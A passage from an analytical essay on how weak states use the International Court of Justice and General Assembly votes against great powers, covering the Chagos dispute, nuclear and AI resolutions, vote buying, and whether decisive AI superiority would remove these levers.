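A realist can explain this outcome with little reference to law. Britain kept the base, the only part of the territory it needed, and gave up title to some uninhabited islands. It ignored the opinion for more than three years, and when it finally negotiated, it had other motives. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Britain was asking African and Asian governments to condemn the occupation of another country's land, while most of them thought Britain itself was occupying Mauritian land. It had also left the European Union and wanted closer relations with India, which supports Mauritius. The memorandum, moreover, was meant to persuade Parliament to accept a costly treaty, so ministers had a strong incentive to make the alternative sound dangerous.

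The motives on that list are not entirely separate from the opinion. Britain's embarrassment over Ukraine was greater because the Court and 116 governments had said that its presence in the islands was unlawful. The sequence of events is also what one would expect if the litigation mattered. Britain resisted after the opinion, tried dissuasion after the boundary ruling and the postal decision, and negotiated when that failed.

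The terms Britain accepted are better evidence that legal pressure mattered. Britain already controlled Diego Garcia rent-free, and in 1965 it had promised to return the islands only when it decided it no longer needed them for defence. A government under no legal pressure would hardly have given up title and agreed to pay at least £120 million a year for a base it already had. British officials may have overestimated the legal danger, as the treaty's critics believe, but even then Mauritius gained from their fear of a judgment. According to Hioureas, the negotiating baseline had shifted by the end from whether the islands would return to the terms of their return.

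In exchange, Mauritius gave up any prospect of removing the base. It had offered for years to let the base stay, which made an agreement possible because Britain and the United States cared far more about using the island than about who had sovereignty over it. The offer also reduced what they had to give up in the eventual bargain.

Events since the treaty stalled have only partly tested the official warnings. In March 2026, Britain allowed American bombers to use Diego Garcia for limited operations against Iranian missile sites. Iran fired missiles at the base and missed. The base could evidently operate in wartime despite Mauritius's unresolved claim. But officials had predicted trouble after a binding judgment, which Mauritius has not yet obtained.

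### The American veto

To ratify the treaty, Britain must pass a law and update its 1966 agreement with the United States. Under the agreement's first clause, the territory "shall remain under United Kingdom sovereignty" (The Aviationist, 2026). In January 2026 Conservatives in the House of Lords argued that ratification would therefore break a promise to Washington. Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) replies that they misread the agreement's intent and context. The legal point would matter little if both governments signed an updated text, and their officials had one ready.

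President Trump would not approve the treaty. His administration had welcomed it in 2025, but in January 2026, while he was pressing Denmark to give up Greenland, he called the transfer "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". Relations worsened when Britain at first refused to let American aircraft attack Iran from Diego Garcia. The treaty's terms had not changed, and they would have given Mauritius no say in Britain's decision.

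The bill had passed the House of Commons in October 2025 and was moving between the two houses when the objection came. Hansard's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2026) records the minister Stephen Doughty telling the Commons on 13 April 2026 that the bill could not be completed in that session. He called the existing position "untenable" and denied that the government had abandoned the treaty. The bill lapsed, and the government had not reintroduced it by 11 November, according to Le Mauricien's *Chagos : échéance initiale confirmée au mois prochain* (2026). In September, after Trump told the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, that the treaty was a "terrible deal", the British defence secretary said that Britain could not go ahead without American support.

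Burnham met the Mauritian prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, whose father Wilson had been advised to frighten, at a Commonwealth summit in early November. They promised a joint plan with a first deadline of December 2026, according to allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre* (2026). But Burnham also said in an interview that he wanted to "recast the arrangement", and that the American agreement with Denmark over Greenland was a possible model, according to Anadolu's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026).

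The model is ambiguous, because either Britain or Mauritius could take Denmark's place as the sovereign that hosts the base. If Britain does, the islands stay British; if Mauritius does, the treaty already provides for this, as Ramgoolam told his parliament on 17 November. allAfrica's *L'île réclame des actes et se prépare à une bataille juridique* (2026) reports that in the same statement he insisted that London and Washington could not settle the matter between themselves. He said that Mauritius was considering every option under international law, and reminded Britain that a state which has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before ratification. That duty is weak, since it ends once a state makes clear that it will not ratify. Neither London nor Washington had replied officially by 23 November, according to Le Mauricien's *La bombe de Diego Garcia à désamorcer aux Chagos !* (2026).

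Mauritius's pressure had worked on Britain, which bore the burden of the dispute. The United States used the base and voted against the 2019 resolution, but lost nothing in the postal union. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) argues that by offering a 99-year lease, Mauritius tied its sovereignty to the changing priorities of great powers. That is fair, though it is hard to see what else Mauritius could have offered. Britain would not have signed a treaty that closed the base, and any treaty that kept it open had to take account of the United States, its main user.

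Mauritius still has the opinion and the boundary judgment, and it now has a signed treaty in which Britain agreed that Mauritius is sovereign over the islands. Ramgoolam says that the treaty recognises an existing title rather than transferring one, so a delay in ratifying it changes nothing in law. Britain would answer that it made a conditional offer and is not bound until ratification, but in a future case its lawyers would have to explain why it signed.

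### The islanders

Much of the moral force of Mauritius's case came from the Chagossians, as the islanders and their descendants call themselves. At the 2018 hearings, Mauritius played the judges a recorded statement by Liseby Elysé, who described being put on a ship as a young woman. But the Court identified the legal wrong as the division of a colony. On that view, the right to self-determination belonged to the people of Mauritius as a whole, including the Chagossians, so the remedy was to give the islands to Mauritius. The Court treated resettlement as a question of the islanders' human rights and left it to the General Assembly.

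Many Chagossians, especially those who have settled in Britain, do not consider themselves Mauritian. They remember how they lived in Mauritius after the expulsion. Britain gave Mauritius £650,000 for their resettlement in the early 1970s, and Mauritius did not pay it out for about five years. On the morning the treaty was signed in May 2025, two women born on Diego Garcia obtained a court order that delayed the signing for a few hours. The following month, a group of UN human rights experts called on the two governments to renegotiate the treaty, partly because it keeps the islanders off Diego Garcia.

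Under the treaty, Mauritius may resettle people on the other islands but does not have to. Mauritius would set up a trust fund for Chagossians, and the single payment into it would be about a quarter of what Mauritius receives in the first year. Chagossians had no seat in the negotiations. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson told the Commons in April 2026 that the failure to consult them properly was the most objectionable part of the process.

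Other Chagossians, including the Chagos Refugees Group, support the treaty because they see it as the only realistic way to return. Olivier Bancoult leads the group from Mauritius, and it has fought Britain in court since the 1990s. Neither government has held a vote among the islanders, so it is unclear which side has the majority.

British rule has not served the Chagossians better. In 2000 Bancoult won a judgment that the ban on their return was unlawful. The government accepted the ruling, then restored the ban in 2004 by royal prerogative, without a vote in Parliament. In 2016 Conservative ministers, whose party now presents itself as the islanders' defender, rejected resettlement.

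Some Chagossians have since tried to return by themselves. On 16 February 2026 a small group led by Misley Mandarin landed on Île du Coin, about 135 miles north of Diego Garcia (BIOT Supreme Court 2026). Officials served them with removal notices two days later, but the BIOT Supreme Court blocked their removal while it considered the case. On 31 March it declared the 2004 ban unlawful and quashed it, and the territory's administration appealed. *Mandarin* (Cormacain 2026) defends the judgment and calls the 2004 order a colonial anachronism.

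A settled population of British citizens would complicate the Mauritian claim politically, since Britain could say, as it does of the Falklands, that the inhabitants should choose. It would probably not change the law as the Court stated it, because the Court considered the people of Mauritius as they were before independence. Mandarin's supporters see this as the root of the problem, because the rule against breaking up a colony gives no separate say to the people Britain removed in order to break it up.

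Mandarin also asked the English courts to make the government reconsider the right of return before any transfer to Mauritius. In November 2026 the Court of Appeal refused. Le Mauricien quotes the court as calling it "nonsensical" to suggest a duty to consult people about keeping things as they are.

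## What majority votes in the General Assembly can do

Mauritius and Vanuatu had to win a vote in the General Assembly before the Court would consider their questions. Requesting an opinion is one of the few things the Assembly can do on its own authority, even if a great power objects. Most of its resolutions are only recommendations, including the 2026 climate resolution and the 1986 call for the United States to comply with the Nicaragua judgment.

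### Seats, new bodies and money

The Assembly decides who represents each member. In October 1971 it voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the government in Beijing as China's only representative at the UN. This also gave Beijing China's permanent seat on the Security Council. The United States had tried to keep a place for the Nationalist government in Taiwan, but it had no veto in the Assembly.

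In 1974 Britain, France and the United States vetoed a Security Council proposal to expel South Africa from the UN over apartheid. The General Assembly had already rejected the credentials of South Africa's delegates, the documents that show whom a government has sent. After the veto, the Assembly's president, the Algerian foreign minister Abdelaziz Bouteflika, ruled that this rejection barred the delegates from taking part in the Assembly's work. Members upheld the ruling by 91 votes to 22, and South Africa did not return until 1994. Lawyers had good reason to call the ruling in effect a suspension, which the UN Charter permits only on the Security Council's recommendation, but no court reversed it.

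In April 2022, after the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, the General Assembly voted 93 to 24, with 58 abstentions, to suspend Russia from the UN Human Rights Council. Russia is the only permanent member of the Security Council that the Assembly has suspended from that body.

The Assembly can also create institutions. Russia repeatedly used its veto to protect the Syrian government. In December 2016, Liechtenstein, a country of under 40,000 people, led a proposal for a UN office to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. The Assembly approved the proposal by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions. Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers. The office cannot prosecute anyone, but prosecutors in several European countries have used its files.

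Control of the budget looks like the strongest of these powers because members must pay what the Assembly assesses, but a UN that lost its largest contributors could not pay for much of what the majority wants. By 1964 the Soviet Union was more than two years behind on its payments because it refused to fund peacekeeping operations that it considered illegal. Under the Charter it should have lost its vote, but it signalled that it might leave the UN. Rather than apply the rule, the Assembly went through almost its whole session without voting on anything, and in August 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty. This also benefited France, which was refusing to pay too. The United States now has the largest share of the regular budget, 22 per cent, and its unpaid dues were the main reason Secretary-General António Guterres warned of financial collapse in January 2026.

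### Emergency sessions

The Assembly can also take up a war when a veto has blocked the Security Council from acting. In November 1950, during the Korean War, American diplomats secured a resolution called Uniting for Peace to get round Soviet vetoes. It lets the Assembly meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including force, if the permanent members disagree and the Council fails to act. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call such a session. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so no veto applies.

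The procedure soon worked against two American allies. In October 1956, after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt and vetoed resolutions in the Council. An emergency session of the Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5, and within days it had set up the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew by the end of the year. American pressure contributed at least as much to their withdrawal as the Assembly did, since Washington refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to leave. The Assembly made leaving easier by letting them hand over to the UN force instead of to Egypt.

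No comparable pressure has worked on Russia. On 2 March 2022 the General Assembly, in emergency session, demanded that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions, but the war continued. In February 2025 a similar Ukrainian text received only 93 votes, with 18 against and 65 abstentions, after the United States had changed sides and voted with Russia. Some governments were tired of the war by then, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the earlier majority had relied on American diplomacy.

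In April 2022 the Assembly adopted another proposal led by Liechtenstein, requiring it to meet within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto. The member need not attend or explain itself, though permanent members generally do. The rule puts slightly more political pressure on permanent members not to use the veto, but does not limit their power to do so.

### When a resolution becomes evidence of law

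A court can later treat a General Assembly recommendation as evidence of customary law, as the International Court of Justice did in the Nicaragua case. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court explained that this depends on the resolution's content, how states adopted it and whether they accepted its terms as law. In 2018 the International Law Commission concluded that a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, without matching practice.

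The declaration on the independence of colonial countries, which the Assembly adopted on 14 December 1960, meets those conditions better than any other resolution. It stated that all peoples have a right to self-determination and that breaking up any country's territory is incompatible with the UN Charter. Eighty-nine states voted for it, none voted against, and nine abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. States then acted in line with the declaration, and 28 more territories became independent during the 1960s.

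In the Chagos case, Britain argued that self-determination had not yet become binding law in 1965, when it detached the islands from Mauritius. The Court disagreed in 2019, citing as evidence the declaration that the General Assembly had adopted in 1960 without Britain's support. It called the declaration a "defining moment" in state practice on decolonisation and observed that no state taking part in the vote had contested the right itself. Some of those that abstained had said only that they needed time.

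The General Assembly's 1960 declaration on colonial independence set a standard, and a date, that a weaker state could later use in court. Empires would have shrunk without it. Britain and France could no longer afford theirs, and Portugal ignored the Assembly until its own army overthrew the government in 1974.

Since 1961 the General Assembly has repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons unlawful, but always with a substantial number of states voting against or abstaining, and the nuclear powers have continued to base their defence on these weapons. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the resolutions fell short of showing a ban under customary international law.

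The votes on Cuba are much more lopsided and have even less legal effect. The Assembly first called for an end to the American embargo in 1992, by 59 votes to 3 with 71 abstentions, and has repeated the call almost every year since. In 2016 the vote was 191 to 0, with President Barack Obama's government abstaining. The 33rd such vote, in October 2025, was 165 to 7 with 12 abstentions, after the Trump administration had lobbied against the text. The embargo remained in place. A 1996 American law lets the president lift it fully only if Cuba meets political conditions set by Congress.

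The size of a majority is a poor guide to a resolution's legal value. The Cuba resolutions condemn one country's policy and leave the general rule on embargoes unclear. Many governments that vote for them impose trade sanctions themselves, so there is no general practice of abstaining from embargoes. The Court also held in Nicaragua's case that a state is ordinarily free to stop trading with another. The votes do make the embargo diplomatically awkward, and they gave Obama an occasion to announce a change of approach, but they did not cause that change.

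### Choosing the judges

Great powers want judges of their own nationality on the International Court of Justice, and the Assembly can block their election. A candidate needs an absolute majority in both the Assembly and the Security Council, which vote at the same time, separately and in secret. By a custom that the Statute does not protect, each permanent member had a judge of its nationality on the Court, although China had none from 1967 to 1985.

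Britain lost its seat on the International Court of Justice in November 2017. Its judge, Christopher Greenwood, was competing with Dalveer Bhandari of India for the last of five places. Nine of the Security Council's fifteen members backed Greenwood in round after round, but the General Assembly favoured Bhandari, by 121 votes to 68 in the last contested ballot. Britain could have asked for a joint conference of the two bodies to break the deadlock, a procedure never used before. It withdrew Greenwood instead, leaving the Court without a British judge for the first time since it opened in 1946. The Assembly had referred the Chagos question to the Court five months earlier, and in both votes Britain had less support than it had assumed.

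Russia also lost its judge on the International Court of Justice in November 2023, when the Court's vice-president, Kirill Gevorgian, lost re-election to Bogdan Aurescu of Romania. But a secret ballot does not always hurt a great power. A month earlier, Russia had failed to win back a seat on the Human Rights Council, but 83 states voted for it, while only 24 had opposed its suspension in an open vote the year before. Evidently some governments were more willing to support Russia in secret.

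The 2026 election went better for the permanent members. On 3 November, Dapo Akande of Britain and François Alabrune of France won in the first round, with 129 and 146 votes in the Assembly, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The 2026 ICJ Election* (2026). Rena Lee of Singapore, with 151 votes, and Mahmoud Hmoud of Jordan also won in that round. Filling the fifth seat took three rounds. Marcelo Vázquez-Bermúdez of Ecuador had nine votes in the Council, a majority, but only 73 in the Assembly. He later withdrew, as Anadolu Agency's *UN elects 5 judges to International Court of Justice for 9-year terms* (2026) reports, and Phoebe Okowa of Kenya kept her seat.

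When the new terms begin in February 2027, every permanent member except Russia will have a judge on the Court. Britain regained its place at Latin America's expense, since no one from the region will succeed the outgoing Brazilian judge. The result offers little sign that weak states will use these elections to punish great powers for defying the Court. But Akande is an eminent scholar of international law, and 43 national groups nominated him, more than any other candidate, so states may have been choosing a judge on merit, as they are supposed to under the Statute.

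A great power that loses its judge loses a voice in the Court's deliberations and some prestige, though it can still appoint a judge ad hoc in its own cases.

### Banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear powers

The Assembly can convene a conference to write a treaty and let it decide by majority. It did this for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, although disarmament talks normally run by consensus, which allows any participant to block them.

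Three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna, built support for a ban. At Nayarit, the Marshall Islands made the statement that later failed to establish a dispute with Britain. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiations on one. The United States had warned its NATO allies in writing that a ban could interfere with the alliance's nuclear defence and urged them to vote no, and almost all of them did.

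The talks on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took only about four weeks of meetings in New York between March and July 2017, with Costa Rican ambassador Elayne Whyte Gómez presiding. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did Japan, Australia and every NATO member except the Netherlands, whose parliament had insisted that it attend. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. It entered into force in January 2021, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification.

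Parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow another state to station them on their territory. They must also help people harmed by nuclear explosions in areas under their control and take steps to clean up contaminated land there. On the day the treaty was adopted, Britain, France and the United States announced that they did not intend ever to join and that it would not change their legal obligations. They were right about their obligations, because a treaty binds only its parties, and a state that consistently objects to a new rule from the outset can avoid it even if the rule later becomes customary law.

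Because the treaty was drafted quickly and without the states that owned the weapons, it could be clear and uncompromising, but it only outlines how a nuclear state might disarm under inspection. Critics in NATO countries also complained that the ban would affect only democracies, where campaigners can pressure governments. Supporters replied that negotiations with the nuclear powers had produced no better treaty in twenty years, and that a clear prohibition might gradually make the weapons harder to defend in public.

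The parties to the nuclear weapons ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The declaration calls on all other states to join the treaty and attacks the "fallacy of nuclear deterrence", a phrase quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

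The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on a practical measure, a UN-managed programme that will match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help from governments and charities. They put off creating a trust fund, so the programme has no guaranteed funding. They also called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control, and warned that AI in command and early warning systems could increase the danger.

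All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, but Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that it had influenced them. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France widened its compensation law for test victims the week of the conference. The timing is suggestive, but both governments reject the treaty and already knew about these groups, because British veterans and French Polynesians have campaigned at home for decades.

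The treaty now has 75 parties, well short of the 122 states that voted for it. Even the Marshall Islands, which voted for the text but relies on the United States for its defence, did not sign it when it opened for signature. On the evidence so far, a majority can make law for itself and keep an issue on the agenda, but it has not been able to make any nuclear power disarm. None has given up a weapon because of the ban, and the conference itself expressed alarm that the arsenals are being modernised.

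A treaty of this kind can affect states outside it. The United States never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but for many years it largely stopped using them. That example has since weakened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, mostly small states with a strong interest in international law, announced that they were leaving the ban. They feared a Russian invasion and concluded that the ban, which Russia ignored and had never accepted, was making them less safe.

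### Votes on artificial intelligence

In March 2024 the United States led a General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. More than 120 states sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. According to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), it asks governments to avoid AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) points out that the text sets goals but does not create rules, a body or a process for drafting a treaty. The resolution also leaves out military uses. In July China followed with a resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, which the United States supported.

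Agreement has since become rarer.

| Date | Subject | Who led it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe AI for development | United States | No vote |
| July 2024 | AI capacity in developing countries | China | No vote |
| December 2024 | Military AI | Netherlands and South Korea | 159–2, 5 abstaining |
| August 2025 | Scientific panel and global dialogue | Costa Rica and Spain | No vote |
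| November 2025 (committee) | Autonomous weapons | Austria | 156–5, 8 abstaining |
| February 2026 | Members of the scientific panel | UN Secretary-General | 117–2, 2 abstaining |
| November 2026 (committee) | UN role in non-military AI | Russia | 79–57, 47 abstaining |

The resolution on military AI was the Assembly's first on the subject. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, it affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of an AI system and led to a report by the Secretary-General on the opportunities and risks of military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it.

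The scientific panel is the nearest the Assembly has come to using a real power over AI. Its forty experts assess the technology's opportunities, risks and effects for all member states, while governments discuss policy in a separate global dialogue with sessions in 2026 and 2027. The United States did not block the creation of the two bodies. But *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that a White House official, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay opposed them.

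The United States could not stop the appointments, but it did not need to, because the panel has no right to enter a laboratory, see an unreleased model or obtain a company's test results. The panel is most likely to help governments that have no AI experts of their own and would otherwise rely on what companies and rival powers tell them.

#### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Most states want a treaty to regulate such weapons. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. These talks run by consensus.

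In *Strained missions*, Bhila (2024) interviewed diplomats in Geneva about what this means for small states in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Sixty-three countries of the Global South had not joined the Convention, whereas every Western state except Andorra had. Consensus talks require technical expertise and staff time that a small mission may not have. Voting in the Assembly requires much less of both, but it also lets governments vote on texts they had no part in writing. Bhila thinks consensus produces more effective rules, because states have to work through the substance before they agree. That advantage disappears if a few military powers use the consensus rule to block any agreement.

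States have used Assembly votes to put outside pressure on the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. In the committee vote of November 2025, 156 states supported Austria's text. The United States, which had voted in favour a year earlier, joined Russia in opposing it. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reports a slightly larger majority, apparently for the committee vote of autumn 2026.

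About three weeks later, the pressure failed to produce a treaty. Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reports that in a message to the Convention's review conference in November, he again asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The conference ended on 21 November by extending the talks for two years, aiming to develop rules by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that American and Russian opposition had weakened the agreement, which left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

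Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have more than enough votes to move the negotiations to the General Assembly. States did this in 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade and the Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. The supporters' hesitation to do the same is understandable after the nuclear ban. A treaty without the United States, Russia and other major producers would mainly bind countries that do not make autonomous weapons, and many of the 156 supporting governments are American allies that would probably not join one. It might still be worth having if it covered the export of components or gave companies a reason to refuse certain work, and more states could join after their governments change.

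#### The Russian text of November 2026

In late November 2026, the Assembly's economic committee voted on a quite different draft from Russia. The draft presents the UN as a place for governments to discuss how civilian AI can help development, and also covers support for the scientific panel and the global dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

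Several states objected to the draft, although little in that summary seems contentious. The United States said it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence another UN process on digital policy before the real discussion had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural.

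Western governments do not oppose every UN text on technology. The committee also adopts a resolution on information technology for development, and in 2025 only Argentina and the United States voted against it (United Nations, 2025). Much of the opposition to the draft was therefore probably due to its sponsor and the way Russia handled it.

The full Assembly is due to consider the Russian text in December 2026, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. All UN members sit on the committee, so the plenary seldom reverses its decisions. If adopted, the text would be a recommendation and would create no new body.

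### Bought and borrowed majorities

An Assembly majority may be poor evidence of what weak states want if great powers can buy votes or write drafts that weak states then vote through. Economists have tested for vote buying with data on foreign aid.

Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele studied 143 countries between 1973 and 2002 and found strong evidence that American aid bought votes in the Assembly. Grants and general budget support had the most effect, which makes sense because ministers can spend that money more freely than money for a particular dam or clinic. The researchers found no similar pattern for the other large Western donors. AidData, a research group, estimated that an African country that voted with China ten per cent more often could expect 86 per cent more Chinese aid.

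Neither result proves that donors simply buy votes. Donors also reward governments that already agree with them, and a new government may move closer to a donor for its own reasons, changing both its votes and its borrowing. An earlier study by Charles Kegley and Steven Hook of the late 1980s, when the United States openly tied aid to voting, found that the policy had not made recipients more compliant.

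A vote in the Security Council appears to be worth much more than one in the Assembly. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that when a country takes one of the Council's ten temporary seats, its American aid rises by 59 per cent and its UN aid by 8 per cent. The increase is larger in years of major diplomatic crises and disappears when the country leaves the Council. These countries always have a vote in the Assembly, so the increase measures the additional value to donors of a vote in the Council, whose decisions can be binding.

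In the clearest public attempt to use aid to sway an Assembly vote, President Trump threatened in December 2017 to cut aid to countries that supported a resolution against his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The resolution passed anyway, by 128 votes to 9. Afghanistan, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Pakistan, all large recipients of American aid, voted for it. The threat may have had more effect on the 35 states that abstained and the 21 that did not vote.

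Vote buying matters more when the margin is small. The Russian AI text would have failed on a tie if 11 of its supporters had voted no or 22 had abstained. A determined great power could perhaps buy that many votes. Defeating the 2025 text on autonomous weapons would have required 76 supporters to vote no instead. No study suggests that anyone can buy votes on that scale, and the two strongest military powers with an interest in doing so were among the five states on the losing side.

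Borrowing is harder to measure. Sputnik quotes a Russian diplomat who said the text's supporters did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate their digital future. Russia has its own reasons to say this. Its companies are far behind the American and Chinese ones, and a larger UN role in civilian AI would do it little harm, while it resists binding rules on military AI.

Still, the votes look less like obedience than this account would predict. The Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, has 134 members and says in its *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) that it represents two thirds of the world's nations. More than fifty members did not vote for the Russian text. Paraguay opposed it. Zambia abstained because poor countries had no secure funding to take part in the next global dialogue. Mexico, which is outside the group, voted in favour but insisted on respect for the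 mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Cuba, a close Russian partner, argued that developing countries should help set the rules for AI, a view that many governments with no liking for Russia would accept.

A weak state can use a great power's sponsorship without sharing its aims. The 1960 declaration on colonialism began with a proposal from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who wanted to embarrass the West. Asian and African governments wrote their own text, and the Assembly rejected the Soviet one and adopted theirs, which the Court later relied on against Britain. On AI, too, the texts with the widest support on contested questions came from Austria, the Netherlands and South Korea. The Russian draft won the votes of barely two fifths of the membership, despite having a permanent member's backing.

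## Which levers decisive AI superiority would remove

In the cases where weak states gained something, the great power still wanted something from other states. Britain, for instance, wanted diplomatic support over Ukraine when it began negotiating about the Chagos Islands. A large enough lead in AI might leave a state wanting nothing from others. No state has had such a lead, so what follows is inference from cases where power was less lopsided.

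### Three sizes of lead

A state whose AI systems are months ahead of its rivals' still competes and bargains with states whose systems are nearly as good.

A state with broad superiority is well ahead in most uses of AI, and other countries run banks, hospitals, ministries and armed forces on services it can withdraw. It still needs foreign goods and cooperation, and the other countries could hurt it if they acted together.

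Decisive AI superiority is a lead large enough for one state to prevail over all others combined and to need little from any of them. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 of a "decisive strategic advantage", in which an actor's advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). Bostrom's definition covers only what the leader could do to others. Whether the leader needs them matters at least as much when weak states use courts and votes, because great powers that gave way to weak states usually did so to keep something they wanted, not because they feared defeat.

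In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure an AI lead in months. Published figures usually count how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The other measure estimates how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. If the leader's AI speeds up its own research, or the follower cannot get chips, a gap of seven months by the first measure could take years to close.

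### Could any state get that far ahead?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of only months could be decisive. He assumes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and build better systems, which then do the research faster. A few months might then separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) traces similar ideas in work by the research organisation RAND and by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. According to this literature, a leader could, for example, use a cyberattack to disable a rival's means of retaliation.

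Forethought, a research group, considers a peaceful route, in which one economy outgrows all the others. Once machines can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn output into more labour and labour into more output, so larger economies may grow faster. The model is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Take two countries that do not trade with each other, one with twice the output of the other. By the time the larger has doubled its output, it is three times the size of the smaller. When it has grown tenfold, it is eleven times the size.

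Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much. Trade also weakens the result, because trading countries grow as a bloc, and a leader with less than half of world output could not outgrow a bloc of all the others. The most serious obstacle is that copying technology is easier than inventing it. Forethought tentatively concludes that the United States or China could outgrow the rest of the world only through a well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, which would mean blocking profitable sales by its own companies.

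A reply on LessWrong to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that copying would become much harder once AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the project. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strict embargo. That condition would be hard to meet, because rivals who expected to be overtaken permanently would have strong reason to attack or impose an embargo.

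In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a single step in capability would be enough for decisive superiority. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking.) If progress comes in steps, a state at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Rivals can also stay close by stealing models. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would keep out a determined and well-funded state. A rival that could not steal the leader's model might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. If the leader rushed, it might lose control of its own AI, and then no state would have the advantage.

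Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end a nuclear state's ability to destroy an attacker's cities, because the state could deliver a bomb in many ways, including smuggling it in ahead of time. It would remain dangerous to invade and could resist coercion over its most vital interests. If Fearon is right, no state will be able to prevail over all others combined. But nuclear deterrence protects only the nine nuclear-armed states and any allies they are willing to defend. Most of the other 184 UN members might still be unable to resist the leading AI power, even if it could not conquer Russia or China.

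*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that states which drop safety rules to race give their adversaries new vulnerabilities to exploit instead of gaining a decisive advantage. In the most recent survey of the dispute, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a state with such an advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Anarchy here means the absence of any authority above states, which is also the premise of formal equality. They think the outcome is very hard to predict, and add that a race would make war over Taiwan more likely because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there.

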